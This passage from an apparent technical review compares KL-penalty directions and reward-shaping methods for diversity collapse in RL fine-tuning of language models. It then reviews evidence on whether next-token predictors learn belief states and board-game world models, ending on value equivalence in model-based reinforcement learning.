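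Σₓ [β q₀(x) + q(x) r(x)] ∇log q(x)

The bracketed expression replaces h, but it contains the model's own probabilities, so it changes whenever the model does. The reward term is still an average over the model's own samples, whichever penalty is used.

This objective has a different optimum, p(x) = β q₀(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. In the three-answer example with equal rewards and β = 0.1, A gets 72.9%, B 18.2%, and the wrong answer 8.9%. With B's reward at 1.2 and β = 0.01, B gets 98.9% and A gets 0.4%. This is still a collapse by most standards, which supports the claim that either penalty can have a narrow target. But 0.4% is far more than the earlier eight in a billion, and a model might still sample A often enough to learn from it. The direction of the penalty changes how steeply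 the target responds to reward, but it does not guarantee coverage.

Some developers may have been using the forward penalty without knowing it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the dominant algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more probable. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, examined the KL term in published GRPO pseudocode and related open-source projects. The usual code estimates KL(q || q₀) correctly from the model's samples, but differentiates the estimate as though the samples did not depend on the model. For a single output, this gives the gradient of the forward penalty, KL(q₀ || q). In small simulated problems, training with this code converged to the forward-penalty optimum instead of the intended one.

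For whole responses, the error is more complicated because the code applies a forward KL at each token, while the model still generates the prefixes. Differentiating the simpler estimate, log[q(x)/q₀(x)], is worse because its gradient averages zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect. Even if a paper describes a reverse-KL penalty, we therefore can't assume that such a penalty caused its GRPO model to lose diversity.

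### Changing the reward to broaden the target

GX-Chen and colleagues use the equal-probability condition to repair the target. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for good responses. Among the sampled responses above it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β [log q₀(z) − log q₀(y)]

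In the three-answer example with equal rewards, A is the anchor and B's reward rises from 1 to 1.139. The target then gives A and B almost exactly 50% each. Rewards below the threshold stay the same.

In the clearest test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had to produce either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. With ordinary training at a range of β values, the model collapsed to a single number in all but one run. With MARA, it produced the two numbers at nearly equal rates in many runs and still learned the required format.

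Results on realistic tasks were more modest. In open-ended chat, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with MARA scored 1.45 or 1.60 on a separate reward model, depending on the penalty's direction, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. It produced 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of response, compared with 4.0 for GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.25. Its score for diversity of meaning did not improve and stayed below the untrained model's. In two molecule-design tasks, MARA found about 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but it did not consistently find a wider range of chemical structures.

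MARA gives equal probability to individual outputs, not to kinds of output. If one solution method has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has ten, the first gets almost all the probability. MARA also cancels the reference model's preferences among good responses, so the reward has to distinguish natural wording from awkward wording. MARA can only correct the rewards of responses that the model samples.

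### The case against reverse KL

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) consider the direction of the divergence the main problem. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, they argue that GRPO implicitly minimises a reverse KL to a reward-weighted distribution and so reinforces the first good solution it finds. Their alternative, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), adds a second loss to GRPO. This loss assigns each response in a sampled group a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the response's reward and α is a temperature. It then penalises the squared differences between these shares and the responses' relative probabilities under the model, adjusted for length.

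DMPO outperformed GRPO on hard optimisation problems, such as finding short tours through a set of cities, with each solution scored relative to a conventional solver's. It reached 43.9% against GRPO's 40.1% when the problems were presented as text, and 43.1% against 38.4% when they were presented as images. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO averaged 44.5% and GRPO 42.5%.

These gains do not show that reverse KL was the cause. The derivation treats GRPO as the limit where the temperature approaches zero and the target shrinks to the highest-reward response. A forward KL to that target would be just as narrow. DMPO works best with a temperature of about 1, so it broadens the target as well as changing the loss. Its loss is a squared error, not a forward KL, and it gives no weight to solutions the model has stopped sampling, because the group of responses comes from the current model. A model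 trained with the matching term but without the GRPO loss scored 38.5% on the image problems, almost the same as GRPO's 38.4%. DMPO's outputs also had lower entropy than GRPO's, so its better scores may come from more effective search rather than greater variety.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, criticise both the reverse-KL penalty and the common practice of using no penalty. They instead penalise divergence from the initial model with a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon term. In experiments on mathematics and database queries, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts. But the forward-KL version also changes the source of the samples. An appendix explains that it is equivalent to maximum-likelihood training on stored responses from the initial model, selected for problems that model had already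 mastered. Training therefore continues to reinforce a solution found in those responses even after the current model has stopped producing it.

That difference could explain why a proof and an experiment in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seem to conflict. The paper proves that with pass-or-fail rewards, both penalties preserve the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers at the optimum. Yet when Qwen3 models trained on mathematics were then trained on chat, the forward penalty usually preserved more mathematical skill. On a scale where 0 is the skill left without any penalty and 100 is the skill before chat training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 73 with the forward penalty and 26 with the reverse. For the smallest model, the scores were much closer, at 71 and 68. The proof assumes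 that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts and that training reaches the optimum. The experiment applied them to different prompts, and the model learns from the reference model's responses under a forward penalty but from its own under a reverse penalty.

### Targets that the model cannot reach

Critics of reverse KL have a stronger argument based on limited capacity. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses pass-or-fail rewards. With these rewards, the target approaches the reference model restricted to correct outputs as β shrinks. This filtered model is closer to the reference model than any other distribution that produces only correct outputs. In the three-answer example, it gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%.

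How small β must be depends on how often the reference model is correct. The target's odds of being correct are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). For a target that is correct 90% of the time, β should be about 0.23 if the reference model is correct 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is correct half the time.

The filtered model itself can't serve as a reverse-KL target for training, because the divergence is infinite for any model that gives a wrong answer even a tiny probability. A small positive β avoids the infinity, but the difference between two imperfect models' scores is then the difference in their accuracy minus β times the difference in their KL from the reference model. As β shrinks, even a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety. A language model can achieve near-perfect accuracy by memorising one correct response, whereas reproducing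 the filtered model requires it to coordinate its choices across the whole response.

Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The nine sequences whose first and last symbols match count as correct. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it cannot use the first symbol when choosing the third. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The best forward-KL fit to the filtered model covered all nine correct sequences, but only about 39% of its outputs were correct, barely more than the reference model's 35%.

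This is the same effect as in the Gaussian example, where the model could not match its target. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a model flexible enough to reach the optimum, so the two analyses are compatible. The disagreement is over which condition is closer to practice. The most direct evidence comes from a study by Germán Kruszewski and colleagues, which Dymetman, a co-author, summarises. They kept the filtered model as the target and varied the divergence between forward and reverse KL. Divergences closer to forward KL gave more diverse outputs and lower precision, as one would expect if the models had not reached the optimum. MARA's results point the other way, because changing only the reward improved coverage with either penalty. The target, the divergence, or both can narrow a model.

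### Collapse during training

A model can also lose variety on the way to a broad target that it is able to represent. Suppose that each answer in the three-answer example has its own adjustable logit, and that training uses the reward alone. The average update to an answer's logit is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the ratio of two answers changes over training time t:

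d/dt log[q(x)/q(y)] = q(x)a(x) − q(y)a(y)

Here a(x) is the advantage. At the start, the average reward is 0.1, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.9, but the update is 0.072 for A and only 0.018 for B. Under these equations, with no sampling noise, the ratio of A to B rises from 4:1 to about 10:1 when half the answers are correct and about 88:1 when 99% are, even though A and B earn the same reward throughout.

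Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call this collapse inevitable under expected-reward training, with or without KL regularisation, because their equation covers only the reward term. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the 4:1 target, though only weakly if β is small. Dymetman found that training with exact gradients and a small β still reached a near-collapsed solution in a version of the three-symbol task where the trained model could represent the filtered model exactly. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate β largely prevented this, so the outcome depended on the path training took.

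Finite samples worsen the problem. In a group of eight responses from the reference model, B is absent 85% of the time, and whenever A appears without B, training reinforces only A. Answers that start out equally likely can also diverge by chance. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a simulation in which GRPO started with three equally likely correct tokens and collapsed onto one, while the total probability of a correct token stayed high. Once a correct token became too rare to appear in the samples, it received almost no signal and did not recover.

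The runs in which a model had to produce 1 or 2 show signs of the same process. The reference model favoured 1 and the rewards were equal, so the target favoured 1 at every value of β. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but some settled on 2 even though the target favoured 1, which suggests that chance early in training decided the outcome.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates two biases in this process. Correct responses that are more probable under the reference model are more likely to be selected for reinforcement, and they also gain more probability when training reinforces every correct response. The selection bias makes the probability ratios between correct responses more unequal, but the second bias can leave them unchanged. For example, if two correct responses A and B rise from 8% to 80% and from 2% to 20%, A gains four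 times as much probability as B, and the ratio stays at 4:1.

Penalising mistakes can also narrow the range of a model's responses. An update that lowers the probability of a wrong response raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable alternative gains most. *Anchored Policy Optimization* describes a cycle in which this effect and the reinforcement of correct responses together suppress valid alternatives. Its remedy restores probability to some of the reference model's more probable options whenever the current model makes an error.

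Much of this narrowing may bring little benefit. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) considers problems that a model solves once in eight attempts. If its true success rate on such a problem is one in eight, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so further training cannot noticeably improve that chance. One success in eight is a noisy estimate, but even a true rate of 1% would give a 92% chance of success within 256 attempts. Further training can still concentrate the model on the solution it already produces most often. Even in the first pass through the data, standard RLVR spends most of its updates on problems with at least one observed success.

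Sinha and colleagues counteract the feedback by dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region, while the corrected method covered all four and reduced the distance to the desired distribution by a factor of about nine. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell by only about 30%. The improvement does not come purely from better training dynamics, because the correction also changes the target. It makes probability proportional to reward, so A and B would get 50% each instead of 80% and 20%.

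### Maximum likelihood on filtered samples

Developers can avoid policy-gradient updates by fine-tuning the model on its own high-reward responses. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret such methods, which include STaR and RAFT, as minimising a forward KL to a filtered target. The objective is mode-covering, but it covers only responses that pass the filter. Even with unlimited samples, the model learns to stop producing responses that fail it, and correct answers that were rare in the reference model stay rare relative to common ones. A stricter filter that keeps only the highest-scoring response would discard A whenever it appeared alongside a B with a reward of 1.2.

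As in any maximum-likelihood training, a finite sample narrows the target further. A sample of 20 responses from the reference model omits B 67% of the time, in which case no term in the loss favors keeping it.

Repeating the procedure compounds the loss, because each round samples from the model that the previous round produced. If every round reproduced the proportions in its sample exactly, B's share of the correct answers would average 20% across runs, but in any single run it would drift until one answer disappeared permanently. B would survive in one run out of five. Real networks generalise between similar responses and may keep some probability on a missing answer, which would slow the drift. Mixing in stored responses from the original model would counteract the drift more directly, because they would still include B.

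## What predicting the whole distribution requires a model to represent

Training on a fixed body of data, unlike training on a model's own filtered samples, keeps exposing the model to whatever it neglects. The argument for coverage relies on the resulting pressure to track every fact that affects what comes next. We can use this argument to derive precisely what a perfect predictor must represent, but we need experiments to determine whether the same holds for trained networks.

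### The argument for belief states

In a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step, two histories are equivalent for prediction if they give every possible continuation the same probability. A predictor can treat equivalent histories alike without losing accuracy. If two histories are not equivalent, the correct next-token probabilities differ after some continuation, so a predictor that can't distinguish the histories will be wrong for at least one of them. A perfect predictor must therefore keep enough information to tell them apart.

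The belief state contains enough, because the rest of the history adds nothing about the future once the probabilities of the hidden states are given. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) puts the condition formally. A quantity b computed from the history is a belief state if, for every bounded function f of the future tokens,

E[f(future) | b] = E[f(future) | history]

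This fixes the information that b must contain but not its format, so any reversible recoding of the probabilities also qualifies.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, with even prior odds. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each tail multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After two heads the odds are 3.24 to 1, so the probability that the coin is biased is 0.764. The probability that the next toss lands heads is then 0.764 × 0.9 + 0.236 × 0.5 = 0.806.

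| Tosses so far | Probability that the coin is biased | Probability of heads next | Likelier side |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.700 | heads |
| two heads | 0.764 | 0.806 | heads |
| one of each, in either order | 0.265 | 0.606 | heads |
| two tails | 0.038 | 0.515 | heads |

A network trained by maximum likelihood needs to compute the third column, which requires the second column or an equivalent, such as the numbers of heads and tails. A network that ignored the tosses could do no better than always giving heads a probability of 0.7. This would increase its loss by 0.029 nats after two heads, and by about 0.10 nats per toss in a long series. A network rewarded only for naming the more likely side can earn the highest possible reward by always answering heads, without representing anything about the coin.

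This contrast is between two tasks, not two directions of KL divergence, because a model trained with reverse KL would also have to represent the belief state to fit the distribution perfectly.

In the coin example, the belief and the next-toss probability determine each other, so a network could keep only the probability. In an example from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), different beliefs can give the same next-bit probabilities. The process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, and the observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. After seeing 01, the observer knows that a random bit comes next and a 0 after that. After 10, the next bit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the bit after it is a 0 only a quarter of the time. A predictor that kept only its next-bit probabilities could not tell these cases apart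 and would make a worse prediction one step later.

A recurrent network's only memory is its current state, so that state must preserve any difference between histories that affects later predictions. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens at every step, so it could in principle work out the difference when it needs it. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the presence of belief states in transformers as a hypothesis to test. They also note that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same data. Prediction can identify only a minimal description of the process, which may differ from the mechanism that produced the data.

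### The first direct test

Shai and colleagues' main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves the point according to Bayes' rule, and repeating these moves folds the triangle into itself. The theory therefore predicts, before anyone trains a network, that the reachable points form a fractal.

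They then trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded its residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A linear probe from the 64 numbers in that vector to the three belief probabilities reproduced the fractal. Its mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of roughly 0.02. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the probe to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

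The fractal is a weaker test than it looks. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the beliefs and the next-token probabilities in Mess3 are linear functions of each other, so a network that computed only the next-token probabilities could produce the same fractal.

The second process, which is more informative, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations matched distances between the true belief states with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-bit probabilities. The network had therefore kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next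 bit.

Probes could read these beliefs only from all the layers together. A perfect predictor also doesn't have to store them linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the same task perfectly without doing so. A failed linear probe therefore wouldn't show that a network lacks the belief state. The experiments also did not establish whether the trained networks used the beliefs that the probes found.

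### Accuracy, interventions and larger models

Later work has measured how closely networks approximate exact inference. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a transformer with 2.68 million parameters learned to predict sequences from hidden-state processes. Up to its training length of 20 tokens, the uncertainty in its predictions differed from that of exact inference by an average of 0.000075 bits. The difference rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 tokens and 0.029 at 50. These errors are still small, but they are more than a hundred times larger, which suggests that the network learned a close approximation suited to its training length rather than the exact rule.

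More training may not close the gap. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, and both their predictions and their match to the ideal beliefs improved steadily. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the probe's error eventually rose and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer cannot compute the exact beliefs and instead learns a nearby representation that it can compute.

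*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports the same belief geometry in several network architectures, not only transformers, and in the most compact form the data allowed. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention in transformers builds up the belief state by moving information between positions.

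Interventions have since provided the causal evidence that the first experiments lacked. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other. The networks represented beliefs about each agent in a separate part of the residual stream. The researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different history and left the other unchanged. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and those of an ideal observer with the altered beliefs. The intervention was less effective for some of the other processes they tried.

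All these networks were tested on the same process they had learned from. Balcells and colleagues instead gave six open language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden-state processes. The researchers had newly designed 30 of these processes, so the models' training data is unlikely to have included them. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. When the researchers wrote a different belief into the activations at the last ten positions, the models' predictions shifted to match it. Random beliefs did not have this effect.

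The high scores warrant caution. For most processes, probes also did surprisingly well on activations from much simpler sequences, in which each letter depended at most on the one before. The models often predicted no better than a predictor that used only the last three to five letters. The belief also includes the next-token probabilities as a linear part, which alone might explain the effect of the edits. Balcells and colleagues showed that they could change the rest of the belief, but not that it influences later predictions.

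Poker is a more natural case of hidden information, and the results there are weaker. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) trained a GPT-2 model on more than two million simulated hands. Nonlinear probes identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy. The player's chance of winning depends on cards the player cannot see, and the probe's estimates of that chance had a correlation of only 0.59 with the simulated values, so they explained about a third of the variance. Even perfect estimates wouldn't have shown that the network had the full belief state, because the chance of winning is only one summary of a belief about the hidden cards.

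### Board states in Othello

Researchers can calculate exact belief states only for fairly small processes. In a board game without hidden information, the belief state is just the position, which makes larger tests possible. Othello is a popular choice because each move places a disc and flips lines of the opponent's discs, so a square can change colour many times, while the written record lists only the squares played.

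In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on millions of randomly generated legal Othello games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that Li et al.'s nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7% of squares in the trained network, compared with 26.2% in an untrained one. Linear probes performed poorly until Neel Nanda and colleagues had them classify discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than by whether they were black or white. This format suits the network because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is.

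The network also uses this board to predict moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the researchers edited the activations at an intermediate layer to flip a disc on the represented board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. Editing the activations along linear directions also worked.

Yuan and Søgaard repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of synthetic games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then learned a mapping from one model's activations to another's, to avoid relying on probes. The models' representations were very similar, and the mapping was up to 99% accurate even when learned without matched examples. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence than probing. The similarity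 suggests that the models learned a common structure, but some of what they share could be features of the move list rather than the board.

When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard present this as a test of longer-term planning, but the moves only had to be legal, so a model that accurately represented the board and the rules should have made few errors.

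### Features that don't help with the next token

Many squares on an Othello board don't affect which moves are legal next, so it is not obvious why a network trained only to predict the next move would represent them. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) identify where the training signal for such features comes from.

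The most obvious source of a feature is direct learning, in which the feature improves the prediction at its own position. Attention also lets later positions use what earlier ones have computed, so the error in a later prediction can change the earlier computation during training. This is called pre-caching. Finally, a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a network that computes a feature where it is useful tends to compute it at other positions too. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

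They retraced the training of an Othello network and estimated how much direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing had each contributed to its representation of the board. Direct learning clearly contributed for squares that affected the next legal moves. For the other squares, its contribution was indistinguishable from zero, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both helped. Linear probes read these other squares less accurately, and the difference grew in the deeper layers.

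In a separate experiment on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about as well as before. A network seems to learn simple syntax from the next token alone, but it needs the signal from later tokens to learn to write a coherent story.

The argument for belief states therefore applies to a perfect predictor, but training moves a model towards that optimum unevenly. To predict Othello games perfectly, a model must represent the state of every square, but a real network learns best the squares that affect the next move.

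### Tests of coherence

That unevenness creates a weakness when two boards allow the same next moves, because a network can represent them identically and still predict the next move perfectly. Rofin and colleagues report that Keyon Vafa and colleagues found Othello-GPT's world model to be fragile in such cases.

Vafa and colleagues' condition for coherence is the deterministic counterpart of the belief-state argument and rests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. They test the two halves of the condition separately. A compression test compares the continuations that the model allows after two histories that lead to the same state. To detect mergers, a distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states, finds the shortest continuations valid after only one of them, and checks whether the model makes the same distinction.

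For example, take the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. Either bit can come next after 01 and after 10. Of these two histories, only 10 can be followed by the pair 01, because the bit after 01 is random and a 0 must follow it. A network that merged the two histories would pass every test of single next bits but fail the distinction test at length two.

These tests require researchers to choose a threshold below which a continuation counts as forbidden, because a language model gives almost every token some probability. They also assume a world with finitely many states. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) avoids both restrictions by searching for valid sequences after which the model makes an illegal move.

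Researchers trained 24 chess models with 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training objectives. The models trained on the three largest sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. An adversary then played White against each model, always choosing the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely. None of the 24 models always replied legally. One model, trained on next-token prediction with 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this adversary and in 67% against an opponent that moved at random.

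A model trained on 16 million human games appeared much more reliable only when games began with openings from its training data. The adversary succeeded in fewer than 40% of those games, but in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. Good players reach only a small part of the legal positions, and the rules this model learned did not extend far beyond that part.

Some of the models learned to predict a uniform distribution over all legal moves instead of the single move played, which is the most literal way to train for the whole distribution. The adversary defeated these models too. Many of the models, especially those trained this way on large datasets, became extremely unreliable once a game ran past 150 moves, the limit in the training data. Training on every legal move therefore didn't ensure that a model tracked the board regardless of the game's length.

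*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) shows that a transformer can learn a usable model of actions from sequences alone. A planning program could use these models to solve problems with new starting points and goals. Standard transformers did not generalise to long sequences unless they used a form of attention that favours the most recent relevant action, but explicit rules extracted from a transformer trained on shorter sequences did generalise. Training also used labelled invalid sequences, which ordinary text rarely provides, so the results are stronger evidence of what the architecture can learn than of what maximum likelihood on valid data produces.

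### What a successful probe shows

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether their chess models used the boards that linear probes found in them. One adversary chose moves to maximize the probe's errors about the board. If the model relied on that board, it should have made more illegal moves. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, this adversary induced an illegal move in only 54% of games, fewer than the opponent that moved at random. The illegal move was legal on the probe's board in only 14% of those cases, so a misread board rarely explains the mistake.

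Training the models to report the board in addition to predicting the next move barely changed their soundness. The activation changes that would improve the board reading were also nearly orthogonal to those that would improve the move prediction. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the causal link between the board probes and the predictions is weak.

This appears to conflict with Karvonen's chess experiments and with Othello-GPT, where editing the network's internal board changed its moves as expected. Some of the difference may be due to the layers used. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where little computation remains before the move is output. The Othello edits changed an intermediate layer, so later layers could still use the board. Information can also be present at several points in a network but affect the output at only one of them. The edits show that a network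 can use its internal board to choose moves, though it does not always do so correctly in the adversarial games.

A probe's accuracy can also mislead because some of what it reads may be obvious from the input. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the answer, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it. In Othello, knowing which player placed each disc, without working out any flips, is enough to label 80% of squares correctly. A linear probe for black and white reached 74%, so its accuracy does not show that the network tracks flips. A linear probe for the current player's discs and the opponent's reached 99%, against a floor of 81%, which does show that the network tracks them.

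The same comparison weakens some well-known findings about language models. Probes of Llama 2 predicted a user's age, gender, education and economic status with 94% to 98% accuracy, which appeared to show that the model represents these traits. Simple counts of words and phrases in the same conversations reached 92% to 98%. But probes for whether a statement is true passed a strict test. Text-based predictors that Garg trained on comparisons of numbers did no better than chance on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97%.

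Floors and ceilings matter particularly when comparing training objectives, because networks trained differently often see different data. In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The best attainable score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the lower R² does not show that the representation got worse. The network recovered 78% of the available information above the floor before the change and 82% after it.

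A probe that outperforms its baseline shows that the network has computed something beyond the surface features of its input. An intervention can also confirm that the network uses the result, but only in the cases the researchers test, so they still need to search for sequences on which the model fails.

### The capacity objection

Maximum likelihood training rewards tracking a feature only for how much it improves prediction. Tracking a new feature of the past can lower a network's cross-entropy by at most the information that the feature adds about the next token, beyond what the network already tracks. Suppose tracking a stylistic habit reduces the loss by 0.1 bits on every token, while tracking whether a bridge has collapsed reduces it by 5 bits once in 10,000 tokens. Over those 10,000 tokens, the habit reduces the total loss by 1,000 bits and the bridge by 5. A network with room for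 only one of them would learn the habit, even if its users cared only about the bridge.

The problem is most visible in images. Training a network to reconstruct pixels with a squared error is equivalent to maximum likelihood under Gaussian noise of fixed variance, so it favours whatever accounts for the most variation in brightness and colour. In 2024, Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun split small photographs into components ranked by how much pixel variance they explained. A classifier given the top components, with 90% of the variance, identified the objects with 45% accuracy, while one given the bottom components, with 20% of the variance, reached 55%. The features most useful for recognising objects are therefore the last ones a network learns when it reconstructs pixels, and a small network may never learn them.

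This result is about pixels and squared error, and it applies only partly to language because people have already left most irrelevant physical detail out of written descriptions. Balestriero and LeCun found that masking parts of an image and training the network to fill them in also reduces the problem, although the benefit depends on the data and the shape of the mask. That method still predicts pixels, so a better choice of inputs and targets can help without abandoning reconstruction.

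The learned summaries that LeCun prefers to pixels can leave out irrelevant detail, but something has to determine what they keep. If a network is trained only to make its summaries predictable, it can do so perfectly by giving every input the same summary, which then contains no information about the input. Even with a safeguard against that, the network could make prediction easier by omitting a small, erratic object that matters a great deal.

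For text, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trains a transformer to predict its own next hidden state, an objective that can supplement the likelihood objective. Suppose a hidden state is enough to predict the next token, and the state and that token together are enough to predict the next hidden state. Then the first state is also enough to predict the token after next and, by induction, the whole future, which makes it a belief state. Predicting the next token rules out the trivial solution in which every hidden state is the same, while predicting the next hidden state makes the network carry forward information it will need later. This addresses the weakness Rofin and colleagues found, because the training signal to keep such information no longer comes only from later tokens. It does not make the network discard predictable but unimportant details, since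 representing them still lowers the next-token loss.

Limited capacity may also constrain models less than the number of possible states suggests. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes into a single stream of tokens. A belief over all their joint states takes 242 numbers, but separate beliefs about each process take only 10 in total. The transformer learned the compact representation, with 11 dimensions accounting for 95% of the variation in its activations. Larger networks with enough capacity for the joint representation also learned the compact one. Ehrlich and colleagues likewise found that the number of dimensions a transformer needs grows in proportion to the number of interacting agents, not exponentially.

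Keeping a separate belief about each part of the world loses some information when the parts are linked. The same study tested this by adding noise that made beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. The networks still learned the compact form, with separate beliefs, first. They kept it throughout training when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded it to recover some of the missing connections. An imperfect predictor may therefore leave out the relations between the parts of its world more than the parts themselves, and a probe that reads each part separately would not detect the omission.

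## What maximising reward requires a model to represent

Unlike maximum likelihood, which favours every feature that improves prediction, reward favours only the features that help an agent choose better actions. In the coin example, the agent could maximise reward by always answering heads. Most environments require more than that, and how much more depends on what the agent has to achieve.

### Bellman updates and value equivalence

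An agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state s′. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state on, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A model of the environment consists of the expected rewards r(s, a) and the transition probabilities p(s′|s, a).

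To compute values, planning programs repeat a calculation called the Bellman update. It takes any guess v at the values of the states and returns a new guess:

T[v](s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′)]

The inner sum runs over the possible next states. The new guess for a state is therefore the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted old guess for the next state. Repeating the update brings any initial guess closer and closer to the policy's true values. With a learned model in place of the true r and p, an agent can evaluate policies without trying them out.

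*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value-equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. Two models can therefore be value-equivalent for one choice of sets and not for another.

### Two models with the same values

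Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two buttons. Either button opens the door to one of three rooms, which contain no coins, one coin and two coins. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each coin it collects in the room, and then the episode ends, so the rooms have values of 0, 1 and 2. The left button actually opens the empty room half the time and the two-coin room half the time. A learned model wrongly predicts that it always opens the one-coin room. With γ = 0.9, the value of pressing the left button is

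Environment: 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.9

Learned model: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The values agree, even though the model predicts an outcome that never happens and gives zero probability to the two that do, so its forward KL from the true distribution is infinite. Many other models would also give the correct value. If the three rooms have probabilities a, b and c, the value is correct whenever b + 2c = 1, which allows any distribution of the form (c, 1 − 2c, c) with c between 0 and 0.5.

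Now suppose the robot must also use the model to evaluate a policy that collects a single coin but leaves a pair of coins behind. Under this policy, the rooms have values of 0, 1 and 0. Pressing the left button is then worth 0 in the environment but 0.9 in the learned model, so the model is no longer value-equivalent. Value equivalence now also requires b = 0, which leaves only the true probabilities (0.5, 0, 0.5). The model's predictions for the right button remain unconstrained until the robot has to evaluate a policy that presses it.

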